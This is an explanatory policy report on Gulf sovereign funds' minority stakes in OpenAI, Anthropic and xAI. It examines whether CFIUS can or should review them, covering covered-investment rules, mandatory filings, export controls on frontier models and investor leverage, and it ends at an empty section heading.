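# Should foreign and sovereign investment in US frontier AI labs face national-security review?

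## Gulf stakes in American AI labs and how foreign investment is reviewed

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign investment in American companies for risks to national security. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and most of its other members head cabinet departments. CFIUS can attach conditions to a foreign purchase or recommend that the President block it. It can also review some minority stakes that give the buyer no control, but many small shareholdings fall outside its authority.

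Since 2024, state-backed investors from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have bought minority stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which are frontier AI labs, or companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. (xAI has since merged into SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.) The stakes are worth billions of dollars, but the few available figures suggest they are small percentages of each company, which give the investors little formal power. However, the investors answer to foreign governments that have their own AI plans. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia wants AI to supply 12% of its economic output by the end of the decade, and that the UAE is aiming for 40% by 2031.

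### Who holds what

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has the broadest portfolio, with shares in all three labs. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), Abu Dhabi's G42, an AI conglomerate, and Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, launched it in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so it is hard to treat MGX as just another fund manager. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, puts its first fund at $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above target.

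The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is a more conventional sovereign wealth fund. It manages more than $580 billion, according to Zawya. It has invested in Anthropic in three successive rounds and also holds a stake in xAI.

Humain is an AI company that Saudi Arabia set up in 2025 with backing from the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's main sovereign fund. It is both a shareholder in xAI and a business partner. Circuit's *Saudi Arabia's Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI* describes a plan for the two companies to build a 500-megawatt data center and for Saudi Arabia to roll out xAI's chatbot, Grok.

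The table lists the main purchases. The lettered "series" are successive sales of new shares by a private company, and the valuations are for the whole company.

| Investor | Owning state | Lab | Round | Date | Investor's amount or share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | UAE | OpenAI | $6.6 billion round at $157 billion | October 2024 | Undisclosed |
| MGX | UAE | OpenAI | Sale of existing shares at $500 billion | October 2025 | Undisclosed |
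| MGX | UAE | OpenAI | $122 billion round at $852 billion (co-lead) | March 2026 | Undisclosed |
| MGX | UAE | Anthropic | Series G, $30 billion at $380 billion (co-lead) | February 2026 | Undisclosed |
| MGX | UAE | Anthropic | Series H, $65 billion at $965 billion | May 2026 | Undisclosed |
| MGX | UAE | Anthropic | Public offering | November 2026 | Undisclosed |
| MGX | UAE | xAI | Series E, $20 billion | Early 2026 | Undisclosed |
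| QIA | Qatar | Anthropic | Series F, G and H | September 2025, February and May 2026 | Undisclosed |
| QIA | Qatar | xAI | Series C | December 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | xAI | Series E | Early 2026 | $3 billion, about 0.24% of the merged SpaceX |

The table marks some amounts "undisclosed" because labs name their backers when they close a round but do not say how much each invested. OpenAI (2026) listed MGX among the co-leads of its March round without giving an amount, and Anthropic (2026) also gave no amount when it named MGX as a "significant" investor in its Series H. The entries for the earlier OpenAI purchases come from press reports, with Arabian Business' *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in OpenAI's record $6.6 billion fundraise* covering 2024 and Wamda (2025) covering the share sale a year later. The table also omits some investments, since MGX counts the March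 round as its fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI.

Public figures still allow a rough estimate of MGX's stake. A week before OpenAI closed the March round, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported that a group of investors would together add about $10 billion. MGX was one of at least eight investors in the group. At a valuation of $852 billion, $10 billion buys less than 1.2% of the company, so MGX probably bought well under 1% in that round. Its total stake could be considerably larger because it also invested in several earlier rounds at far lower prices.

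An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm's stake in Anthropic showed an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the close of Anthropic's first trading day, Varghese reports. Anthropic was then worth roughly $1.7 trillion, judging from its valuation at that day's peak price. The stake must be worth the gain plus whatever MGX paid, which puts it above 1% of the company. That is small next to the founders' control, but *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 界面, describes MGX as one of Anthropic's largest institutional shareholders, excluding the founders and strategic partners.

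Singapore's state investors also hold stakes in American AI labs. GIC, which manages the country's foreign reserves, co-led Anthropic's Series H, and Temasek bought into both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. A rule requiring CFIUS review of every sovereign investor would also apply to GIC and Temasek.

### A stake in Stargate is not a stake in OpenAI

People often confuse MGX's shares in OpenAI with its part in Stargate, the venture to build data centers for OpenAI in the United States. When OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, it named SoftBank, Oracle, MGX and itself as the initial equity funders. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. The stated plan was to invest $500 billion over four years.

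An equity partner in Stargate owns part of a company that builds and finances computing sites. That stake does not give it shares in OpenAI, votes at OpenAI or rights in OpenAI's models. The security concerns at a lab are research, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and corporate decisions, while those at a data center are physical access, power supply and the machines themselves. In *CFIUS at 50* (2026), the law firm Kirkland & Ellis expects CFIUS to presume that foreign investment in American data-center capacity is sensitive, and to closely examine minority investors with observer seats or access to system architecture.

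The name causes further confusion because there is also a Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi on a campus that G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Hancock puts the cost of the campus at about $30 billion. Stargate UAE involves American technology going to the Gulf, so it is mainly a matter for export controls rather than CFIUS, which reviews foreign investment in the United States.

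### What the public listings changed

Two of the three labs are now publicly traded, Anthropic directly and xAI as part of SpaceX. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June 2026 listing, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion on November 19, selling shares at $83 each, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Humain's xAI shares had already become SpaceX shares. At the $1.77 trillion valuation that Hancock reported on the eve of SpaceX's listing, Humain's 0.24% stake would be worth about $4.2 billion, before any dilution from new shares.

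Once a lab is listed, a Gulf fund has a market price for its stake, can sell more easily, and can buy more shares without the company's invitation. MGX bought more Anthropic stock in the offering, but extra shares bring very little extra influence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a trust with no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board, and a company of the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Public investors buy Class A shares with one vote each, so on those matters they could not outvote the founders even if they all voted together.

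Listing improved disclosure less than one might expect, because American securities rules require a listed company to name the holders of more than 5% of a class of its voting shares, and a stake of 1% or 2% falls below that threshold. CFIUS can still review foreign investment in listed companies. Lattice, Qualcomm and U.S. Steel were all publicly traded when presidents blocked foreign bids for them.

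OpenAI is still private. It filed confidential paperwork for an offering in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but in November its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of being ready in 2027. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, adds that MGX was among the existing investors in talks about another private round of around $30 billion. Two days later, Reuters reported a smaller sum at a lower valuation in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). OpenAI and its Gulf investors therefore still negotiate the terms of each new purchase privately.

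### How a CFIUS review works

CFIUS has nine voting members: the Secretaries of the Treasury, State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy, the Attorney General, the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office. The Secretary of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence are nonvoting members. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) is the clearest short account of how the committee reviews a deal.

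It usually begins with a choice by the parties, because most filings are voluntary. The law makes filing mandatory in two situations. One is a foreign government's acquisition of a "substantial interest" in a TID US business, meaning an American business that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The other involves businesses whose critical technologies need an export license. (The exact tests, which decide whether a stake in an AI lab qualifies, come in the next section.)

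The parties then choose between filing a declaration and filing a notice. A declaration is short and free to file, and CFIUS assesses it within 30 days. A notice is longer and opens a 45-day review. CFIUS can respond to a declaration by asking for a notice, in which case the parties have generally lost more time than they hoped to save. Kirkland & Ellis reports that in 2025 CFIUS cleared 92 of 140 declarations and asked for a notice in 36 cases.

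During the review, the Treasury and a second lead agency work from a threat analysis by the Director of National Intelligence. They consider what the investor might do, where the American business is vulnerable, and how much harm would follow. The case moves to an investigation of up to 45 more days if they find an unresolved threat, if a foreign government controls the deal, or if the deal would give a foreigner control of critical infrastructure. CFIUS can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. In 2025, 114 of the 207 notices went to investigation.

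Most deals that raise concerns end in negotiation. CFIUS can make its approval depend on a mitigation agreement, a set of binding conditions that a lead agency then monitors, sometimes for years. The conditions can bar certain people from certain jobs, require a security officer to approve visits by foreign nationals, or give the investor's voting rights to a proxy whom CFIUS accepts. A proxy matters for a minority stake because the investor keeps its financial interest but loses its influence. CFIUS used mitigation on 25 notices in 2025, about 12% of the total. It was monitoring 234 agreements that year but made only 40 site visits, down from 79 the year before. Kirkland & Ellis attribute the drop mostly to lapses in government funding. They may be right, but how well an agreement protects still depends on how well someone checks compliance.

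When time runs short, parties often withdraw a notice and file it again, which restarts the review. They did so 51 times in 2025. If CFIUS still cannot resolve its concerns and the parties will not abandon the deal, it can recommend that the President prohibit it. The President then has 15 days to decide. To issue an order, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might act to impair national security, and that no other law offers adequate protection. Presidents have issued 11 such orders since 1990, nine involving Chinese-linked buyers and none involving a buyer from the Gulf.

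Clearance gives a deal a safe harbor, which means CFIUS will not normally reopen it unless the parties misled the committee or break their agreement with it. This protection is the main reason to file when the law does not require it. An unfiled deal stays open to review indefinitely, and the President can order the investor to sell years after closing. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems, an American audiovisual equipment maker it had bought in 2020. CFIUS now has an office dedicated to finding unfiled deals. In 2025 it found thousands, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine.

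Investors from the UAE filed 61 notices with CFIUS between 2023 and 2025, about 9% of all notices and nearly as many as Japanese investors filed. CFIUS keeps individual filings confidential, so these totals don't show whether any of the notices concerned an AI lab.

### Chinese venture capital and the 2018 law

Congress has tended to strengthen CFIUS in response to investment from one country at a time. Japanese purchases of defense-related firms prompted the 1988 law that set out the review process and let presidents block deals. Congress strengthened CFIUS again in 2007, after a UAE company's plan to take over commercial operations at six American ports caused an uproar in Washington. By 2016 the concern was Chinese investment.

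CFIUS could already deal with Chinese takeovers. President Obama stopped a Chinese-backed bid for the chip-equipment maker Aixtron in 2016, and President Trump stopped another for the chipmaker Lattice in 2017. But the committee had jurisdiction only over deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business, and venture capital deals seldom do. A venture investor typically buys a modest share of a young company alongside several others, and may also get a board seat or regular conversations with the founders about what they are building. A Chinese fund could have all of that without coming close to control.

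Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh made the case for closing this gap in *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (2018), a study for the Defense Department's Silicon Valley outpost, then called the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental. Officials had circulated a draft in Washington in 2017. They argued that start-ups, rather than defense contractors, were now doing much of the important early work in AI, robotics, autonomous vehicles and virtual reality, fields that China's government had made national priorities. By investing in a start-up, a Chinese backer could learn where a technology was heading before the Pentagon took an interest in it. No American agency was keeping track of this, because CFIUS and the export-control system each covered only part of it.

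Their best-known figure is that Chinese investors took part in 10% to 16% of all American venture deals between 2015 and 2017. This rate counts a round in full even if one Chinese fund put in a small sum beside ten American ones. The Chinese share of the money was lower, and the figure does not measure how often the investor obtained a board seat or saw anything technical. It also covers private companies such as Tencent and Alibaba alongside state funds, on the view that the Chinese state could call on either. That view is defensible, but it is a judgment about Chinese politics that the deal data cannot establish.

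The numbers showed that Chinese investment had become routine in a market that CFIUS barely touched, but not that technology had leaked through these stakes, or how much. Arguably, nobody had been looking, so the lack of documented cases proved little either way. Congress was in effect deciding whether to act on an opportunity for harm without knowing how much harm had been done.

Senators John Cornyn and Dianne Feinstein introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) in November 2017, with a companion bill from Representative Robert Pittenger in the House. An early version would have let CFIUS review some transfers of technology to joint ventures abroad. American companies objected, and Congress instead covered those transfers in a new export-control law passed in the same package. President Trump signed both in August 2018 as part of the annual defense authorization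 act.

FIRRMA's central change was to let CFIUS review covered investments, which are stakes in a TID US business that don't give the investor control but do give it technical access, a board or observer seat, or a part in key decisions. Congress also made some filings mandatory for the first time, lengthened the initial review from 30 days to 45, extended CFIUS's authority to property near military bases and ports, and told the committee to search for deals that nobody had filed. The same statute applies to Chinese investors and to Gulf funds that buy into American AI companies.

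## When a minority stake in an AI lab can be reviewed

CFIUS's authority to review a foreign stake depends less on the stake's size than on the rights attached to it. A 4% stake can fall within that authority while an 8% stake falls outside it. CFIUS can also review some stakes that the parties have no duty to report.

### Control, covered investment and passive stake

The definitions are in Part 800 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the government's online edition (eCFR), defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not the holder uses it. These matters include selling the main assets, approving the budget, relocating research facilities, appointing senior managers and setting the policy on confidential technical information.

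The regulation sets no minimum shareholding for control. In its examples, an investor with 7% of the votes has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts, and an investor with 9% has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control. Some protective rights don't count as control either, including the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution. A Gulf fund therefore doesn't move closer to control by buying shares in each round to keep its percentage steady. But CFIUS considers whether several foreign shareholders belong to the same state, so it could look at MGX and Mubadala together if both held shares in one lab.

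A covered investment needs much less than control. Under FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, a copy of the rule on a legal reference site, a non-controlling stake in a TID US business becomes reviewable if it gives the investor any one of these:

- access to material nonpublic technical information that the business holds;
- a board seat, an observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate a director;
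- involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data.

Again there is no minimum size. One of the government's examples is a 4% stake with the right to observe board meetings.

The CFIUS statute, in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, limits "technical information" to nonpublic knowledge about the design, location or operation of critical infrastructure, and nonpublic information necessary to develop or produce critical technologies. Financial information is exempt, so a lab can show an investor its revenue figures without creating a covered investment. A lab's training methods count only if its models are critical technologies, and whether they are is unsettled.

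A passive stake carries none of these rights. The legal test in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.243 Solely for the purpose of passive investment* also depends on intent. The investor must not plan to exercise control, and must not have or develop "any purpose other than passive investment". CFIUS does not treat a holding of 10% or less on those terms as a takeover. A holding that small is not exempt on size alone, as the example of the 9% investor with a veto shows.

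Humain might well fail the intent test, since it is also xAI's business partner. But CFIUS could still review its shares only if it found that Humain had control or one of the three rights. A strategic investor with a large commercial partnership but no formal rights can therefore be outside the committee's authority even if it isn't passive.

Under the statute, CFIUS can review a change in an existing investor's rights. If a lab sold MGX ordinary shares and gave it an observer seat two years later, the committee could review the new arrangement. It can also review deals designed to evade the law.

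### Exceptions for funds and for four countries

Gulf money can also reach a lab through an American venture fund. A foreign investor in such a fund is usually a limited partner, who supplies money but does not manage the fund. eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* lets a foreign limited partner sit on the fund's advisory committee without making a covered investment, under several conditions. Only a general partner that is not foreign may manage the fund. The foreign investor must not control the fund's investment decisions or be able to dismiss the general partner unilaterally, and must not gain any of the three rights in the companies the fund invests in.

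This exception would help the QIA if it invested in a Californian fund that then bought Anthropic shares. It does little for MGX, which buys shares directly and is itself a foreign manager. The exception also no longer applies if the limited partner receives technical information, in which case the limited partner may have to file even though the fund does not.

The other exception is for qualifying investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They are exempt from the covered-investment rules, though CFIUS can still review their takeovers. The Congressional Research Service lists only these four countries, so neither Singapore nor any Gulf state has the exemption.

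### When the parties must file

When CFIUS may review a stake, the parties have to file only if it meets one of the two tests in eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*. If it does, they must submit a declaration or a full notice at least 30 days before closing.

The substantial-interest test, the one aimed at governments, applies when an investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a TID US business and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the investor. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* explains how to count ownership through a chain of companies. If a state owns 75% of a holding company that owns 51% of the investor, the holding company is a majority parent and counts as owning all of the investor, so the state's share is 75%. If the holding company owns only 49% of the investor, the state's share is 75% of 49%, or 36.75%, which is below the 49% threshold. For a fund under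 a general partner, the threshold applies to the state's share of the general partner.

For the labs, this arithmetic hardly matters, because no sovereign investor is known to be anywhere near 25%. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, a quarter of the company would have cost about $241 billion. The whole Series H round raised $65 billion, or 6.7% of the company, so a single Gulf fund could have bought every share on offer without meeting the test. Humain's 0.24% of SpaceX is about a hundredth of the threshold. (The test counts votes rather than money, and SpaceX's *S-1/A* describes two classes of common stock, so the real price of a quarter of the votes could differ.)

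The Treasury could lower the threshold, but not below 10%. Congress left the definition of a "substantial" interest to regulation but excluded any interest of less than 10% of the votes. Ten percent of Anthropic would still have cost $96.5 billion in May. Requiring sovereign investors to report stakes of 1% or 2% under this test would take a new statute.

The critical-technology test has no size threshold. It applies when an investor gains control of, or makes a covered investment in, an American business that develops a critical technology, and exporting that technology to the investor would require US authorization. Because export requirements vary by country, the same observer seat might require a filing from an Emirati fund but not from a Japanese one. The parties must also apply the test to the investor's larger shareholders. They must generally ignore license exceptions, so a company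 that could lawfully ship the technology without a license may still have to file.

The table applies the rules to a UAE fund that buys 1% of a lab. The middle column assumes the lab is a TID US business only because it holds sensitive personal data, as any company that stores millions of Americans' chatbot conversations plausibly does. The right-hand column assumes the lab's models are also critical technologies that need an export license for the UAE.

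| What the fund gets with its 1% | Lab covered only through personal data | Models are also critical technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and nothing else | Outside CFIUS's authority | Outside CFIUS's authority |
| Observer seat on the board | CFIUS may review; no duty to file | CFIUS may review; parties must file |
| Briefings on how the models are trained | Outside CFIUS's authority | CFIUS may review; parties must file |
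| Veto over dismissing senior executives | CFIUS may review; no duty to file | CFIUS may review; parties must file |

Of the four packages in the table, briefings probably do the most to help a state that wants to build its own models, yet CFIUS may have no authority over them if frontier models are not critical technologies. CFIUS could more easily review an investment that gave the investor a silent observer at board meetings.

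SpaceX is a simpler case than the other labs because it builds rockets, and critical technologies include everything on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of controlled defense articles. Humain therefore holds shares in a company that develops critical technologies, regardless of Grok's legal status. Those shares alone don't require a filing, but if SpaceX offered Humain an observer seat, the parties would almost certainly have to file.

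Parties decide for themselves whether they meet these tests, and some get it wrong or knowingly don't file. Kirkland & Ellis counts two formal findings in 2025 that parties had failed to make a mandatory filing. CFIUS disclosed no penalties for that year.

### Are frontier models critical technologies?

eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* contains no entry for artificial intelligence. It borrows from other lists: munitions, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and items on the Commerce Department's export-control list that are there for certain reasons, such as regional stability. It also includes "emerging and foundational technologies" controlled under section 4817 of Title 50, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A frontier model is a critical technology only if the government has controlled its export in one of these ways.

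The Biden administration nearly settled the matter in January 2025, when its AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to model weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. Accounts of its legal status differ. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* refers to an announcement that Commerce would rescind it, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. The difference could matter for CFIUS because the definition depends on whether an item is on the control list, and an unenforced entry is still on the list. Still, it would be strange for the committee to penalize a lab for overlooking a control that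 the administration had publicly abandoned.

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person anywhere could access its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The government believed there was a way around the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

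On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. His letter described "significant progress" in talks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the withdrawal.

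Lutnick cited section 4817 as one of his two legal grounds, and the CFIUS statute expressly counts technologies controlled under that section as critical. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* reports that Commerce has taken the same view. This seems to mean that Anthropic was developing critical technologies for 18 days in June 2026, and that any Gulf investor who signed a deal for an observer seat in that period would have had to file with CFIUS. This is an inference from the texts, and neither Commerce nor CFIUS has publicly confirmed it.

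A serious argument against this is that Section 4817 authorizes controls, including interim ones that Commerce imposes by informing a single company, only on technology that the government has identified through an interagency process. That process must include a public comment period, according to the text on FindLaw. Four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed it, in a letter published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that letters informing single companies of controls did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reports.

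Kessler may be right about Lutnick's other ground, a regulation that lets Commerce require licenses where it sees a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. But that regulation controls items based on how someone might use them, and the definition of critical technologies does not include controls of that kind. The letter changed nothing for CFIUS if that was its only valid ground.

Critics of the letter also argued that using a model over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce treated remote access to software as outside export controls. The objection is strong against the order Anthropic received, but it matters less for investment review, because the filing requirement depends on whether sending the technology itself to the investor would need a license. Handing over model weights looks much more like an export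 than answering a prompt does.

None of this could have created a duty to report the Gulf purchases in Anthropic's May round. An early-June report in The State of AI said the round had closed the week before, and *Anthropic* (Rolfes 2026) was already using the $965 billion valuation on June 9. The regulation fixes a technology's status no later than the date of a binding agreement. In its example, the parties have no duty to file when the government adds a company's product to the munitions list after signing but before closing, though CFIUS may still be able to review the deal. MGX's purchase in Anthropic's November offering came more than four months after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

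So a lab's status under investment law can change suddenly because of a letter about something other than investment, in this case a flaw in a cybersecurity safeguard. It may also depend on whether the government orders a restriction or requests one. On the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, another developer announced that it was limiting its new models to trusted partners at the government's request. A voluntary limit is not an export control, so it would not make those models critical technologies.

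### Two Gulf investments in chip companies

Two earlier cases show how CFIUS has handled Gulf stakes in AI companies. Both involved chip designers, though, and chips fit the export-control lists far more easily than AI models do.

G42 was an investor in Cerebras, a Californian maker of AI chips, and also its main customer, accounting for 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024, according to Cerebras's September 2024 prospectus. G42 had agreed to buy another $335 million of shares, and the companies filed a voluntary notice with CFIUS. They then changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and asked to withdraw the notice, arguing that CFIUS no longer had authority. The case still continued until March 2025, when Cerebras announced that it had clearance, and it delayed the company's public listing.

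The companies' argument was reasonable but incomplete. Removing an investor's voting rights makes control less likely, but none of the three rights that make an investment covered is a right to vote. A non-voting shareholder can still receive technical briefings, and a customer that buys most of a chip maker's output has many opportunities to ask for them.

In the other case, Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round for Rain AI, a chip start-up that Sam Altman had also backed. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the Biden administration had made Prosperity7 sell its shares after a CFIUS review. The government did not publish its reasons, so it is unclear whether the concern was Saudi Arabia itself, its ties to China or something in the terms of the deal. No president issued an order, which suggests that the fund agreed to sell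 before the case reached that stage. None of the 11 presidential orders on record involved a Gulf buyer, so counting only those orders understates what CFIUS has done to Gulf investors.

No CFIUS review of a Gulf stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI is publicly known. That is only weak evidence that none has taken place, because the statute keeps filings confidential, with exceptions for Congress, court proceedings and cases where the parties consent. The public learned about the Cerebras notice because Cerebras disclosed it to prospective shareholders, and about Rain AI because someone told a reporter.

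## What a Gulf state could gain from a stake in an AI lab

The case for screening these stakes holds only if four premises are true, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is that Gulf funds can act for their governments. The second is that a stake can bring technical access, or influence over a lab that needs more money. The third is that Gulf interests may diverge from American ones, or that technology may pass through the Gulf to China. The fourth is that investment review handles these dangers better than export controls, lab security or contract terms.

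### Gulf funds can act for their governments

For the UAE this is hard to dispute. Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42 and oversees Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that advertises $105 billion of assets. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a think-tank study whose authors met Emirati officials in late 2024, reports that a state-backed AI council helped to found MGX. Emirati security officials who wanted something from MGX would not need to pressure its management, because the most senior of them chairs the company. Similarly, Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the Public Investment Fund and Humain.

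Emirati companies also have a history of intelligence work. DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm, took part in years of hacking and surveillance of journalists and dissidents, according to WIRED reporting cited by CSIS. It dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee note that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, previously ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool.

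The best counterargument is that these funds have strong reasons not to misuse a stake. MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic alone, and a fund caught misusing a stake could expect to lose its place in later American deals. No public evidence shows that MGX, the QIA or Humain has misused a stake in a lab. These incentives make abuse less likely, but a fund's motives can change in a crisis even if its chairman stays the same.

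### Access to technology, and the need for the next round

A 1% shareholding gives its owner no right to see how a lab trains its models, and no Gulf investor is publicly known to have received such access. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, argues that the law can separate financial from technological participation, so that "capital may cross borders, but not knowledge". The law can do this only for technology the government has placed under controls, and it is unsettled whether those controls cover frontier models. Still, a lab has commercial reasons to keep its methods from a shareholder that also owns part of its rivals.

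Influence through money is harder to rule out. Anthropic is the best case to study because its chief executive described the problem in writing.

In early 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling Anthropic shares that it had bought for $500 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* reports that Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national-security grounds and that its founders had the right to reject potential investors. Anthropic did not rule out all Gulf money, since an Emirati firm bought part of the FTX stake, which Kurko (2025) mentions in passing in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*.

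By July 2025 Dario Amodei had decided to seek Emirati and Qatari investment, and he explained why to Anthropic staff in an internal message that WIRED obtained. His reasons were mostly competitive. He wrote that the region had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without that money. Rivals were already taking it. He would have preferred a common position across the industry, but thought that a company refusing alone would fall behind.

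The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* also reports Amodei's objections. He accepted, with some discomfort, that the investment would enrich dictators. Anthropic would keep the investments "purely financial" to deny the investors leverage, but Amodei doubted this would fully work, because the prospect of money in later rounds could give investors "some soft power, making it a bit harder to resist these things". He also worried that the largest sums might come only with further concessions.

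Two months later, Anthropic named the QIA as a significant investor in a funding round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) presented the round as an opening to Middle Eastern sovereign wealth. By February 2026, MGX was co-leading a round. A co-lead usually helps negotiate the price and terms, which is a broader role than the one Amodei had described, although no public evidence suggests that MGX received special rights.

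Anthropic's voting structure leaves control with a trust and the founders, which is the obvious answer to the worry that a Gulf investor would gain influence over the company. Anthropic also has non-voting shares, held mainly by strategic business partners. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and reads the prospectus as letting them overrule the trust if employees side with them. A Gulf fund that wanted to change the company's policy would have to persuade the founders.

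Amodei's worry applies even to an investor with no votes, who can still decline to invest next time. Mowshowitz, who writes widely on AI risk, counts $131 billion on hand when Anthropic filed, against compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. Even if all $81.3 billion from the November offering had gone to Anthropic, its cash would have covered only about a quarter of those commitments. Revenue will pay for some of the rest, since Anthropic's cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, but the company will probably need outside money again.

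Anthropic still depends on investors, but since its listing it can sell shares to anyone. While it was private, it had to negotiate with the few institutions that could invest billions at a time, and Gulf funds were prominent among them. MGX could threaten to sell its shares, but a large sale would also hurt MGX. The listing has probably reduced Gulf leverage more than the voting structure has.

### OpenAI's defense of Gulf capital

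OpenAI's leaders have expressed less concern in public. In a July 2024 *Washington Post* essay, *Who Will Control the Future of AI?*, chief executive Sam Altman argued that the world would get either AI led by the United States and its allies or authoritarian AI, with "no third option". When critics attacked the Trump administration's chip deals with the Gulf in May 2025, Altman told White House adviser David Sacks on X that the deals were "extremely smart" and the critics "naive". Their defense combines three claims.

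One argument is that OpenAI needs the capital. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which no company of its size could pay from revenue. OpenAI therefore needs a great deal of outside money, but it is less clear that it needs Gulf money. The investor group that included MGX was expected to supply only about 8% of OpenAI's March 2026 round, and OpenAI could probably have replaced that money, perhaps by selling shares at a lower price. Rostoum goes further and calls America's embrace of foreign investment a political choice more than a financial necessity. That seems too strong for a lab trying to raise $100 billion privately, though Anthropic's offering suggests that public markets can supply a lot of capital.

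Another claim is that partnership draws Gulf states toward American technology. The evidence for this is decent, but it concerns chips. Emirati officials told CSIS that America's technological lead was the key reason they were willing to break with China in AI. They wanted the best hardware, and permission to buy OpenAI shares would have been a poor substitute. Shares do add a financial incentive, because a fund with billions in American labs loses money if Chinese competitors overtake them, though the fund could hedge by investing in those competitors too.

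The last claim is that refusal would favor China, which is plausible for data centers. Microsoft executives told CSIS that Chinese companies would have taken the Emirati contracts if Microsoft had not, and Huawei was openly seeking the same customers. Refusing a share purchase, by contrast, leaves a Gulf fund with cash to invest elsewhere. Some of that cash might go to Chinese AI companies, and G42 once owned shares in ByteDance. But CSIS identifies the supply of advanced chips as the main constraint on Chinese AI, and Emirati money cannot easily fix that.

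### Microsoft, G42 and the Chinese connection

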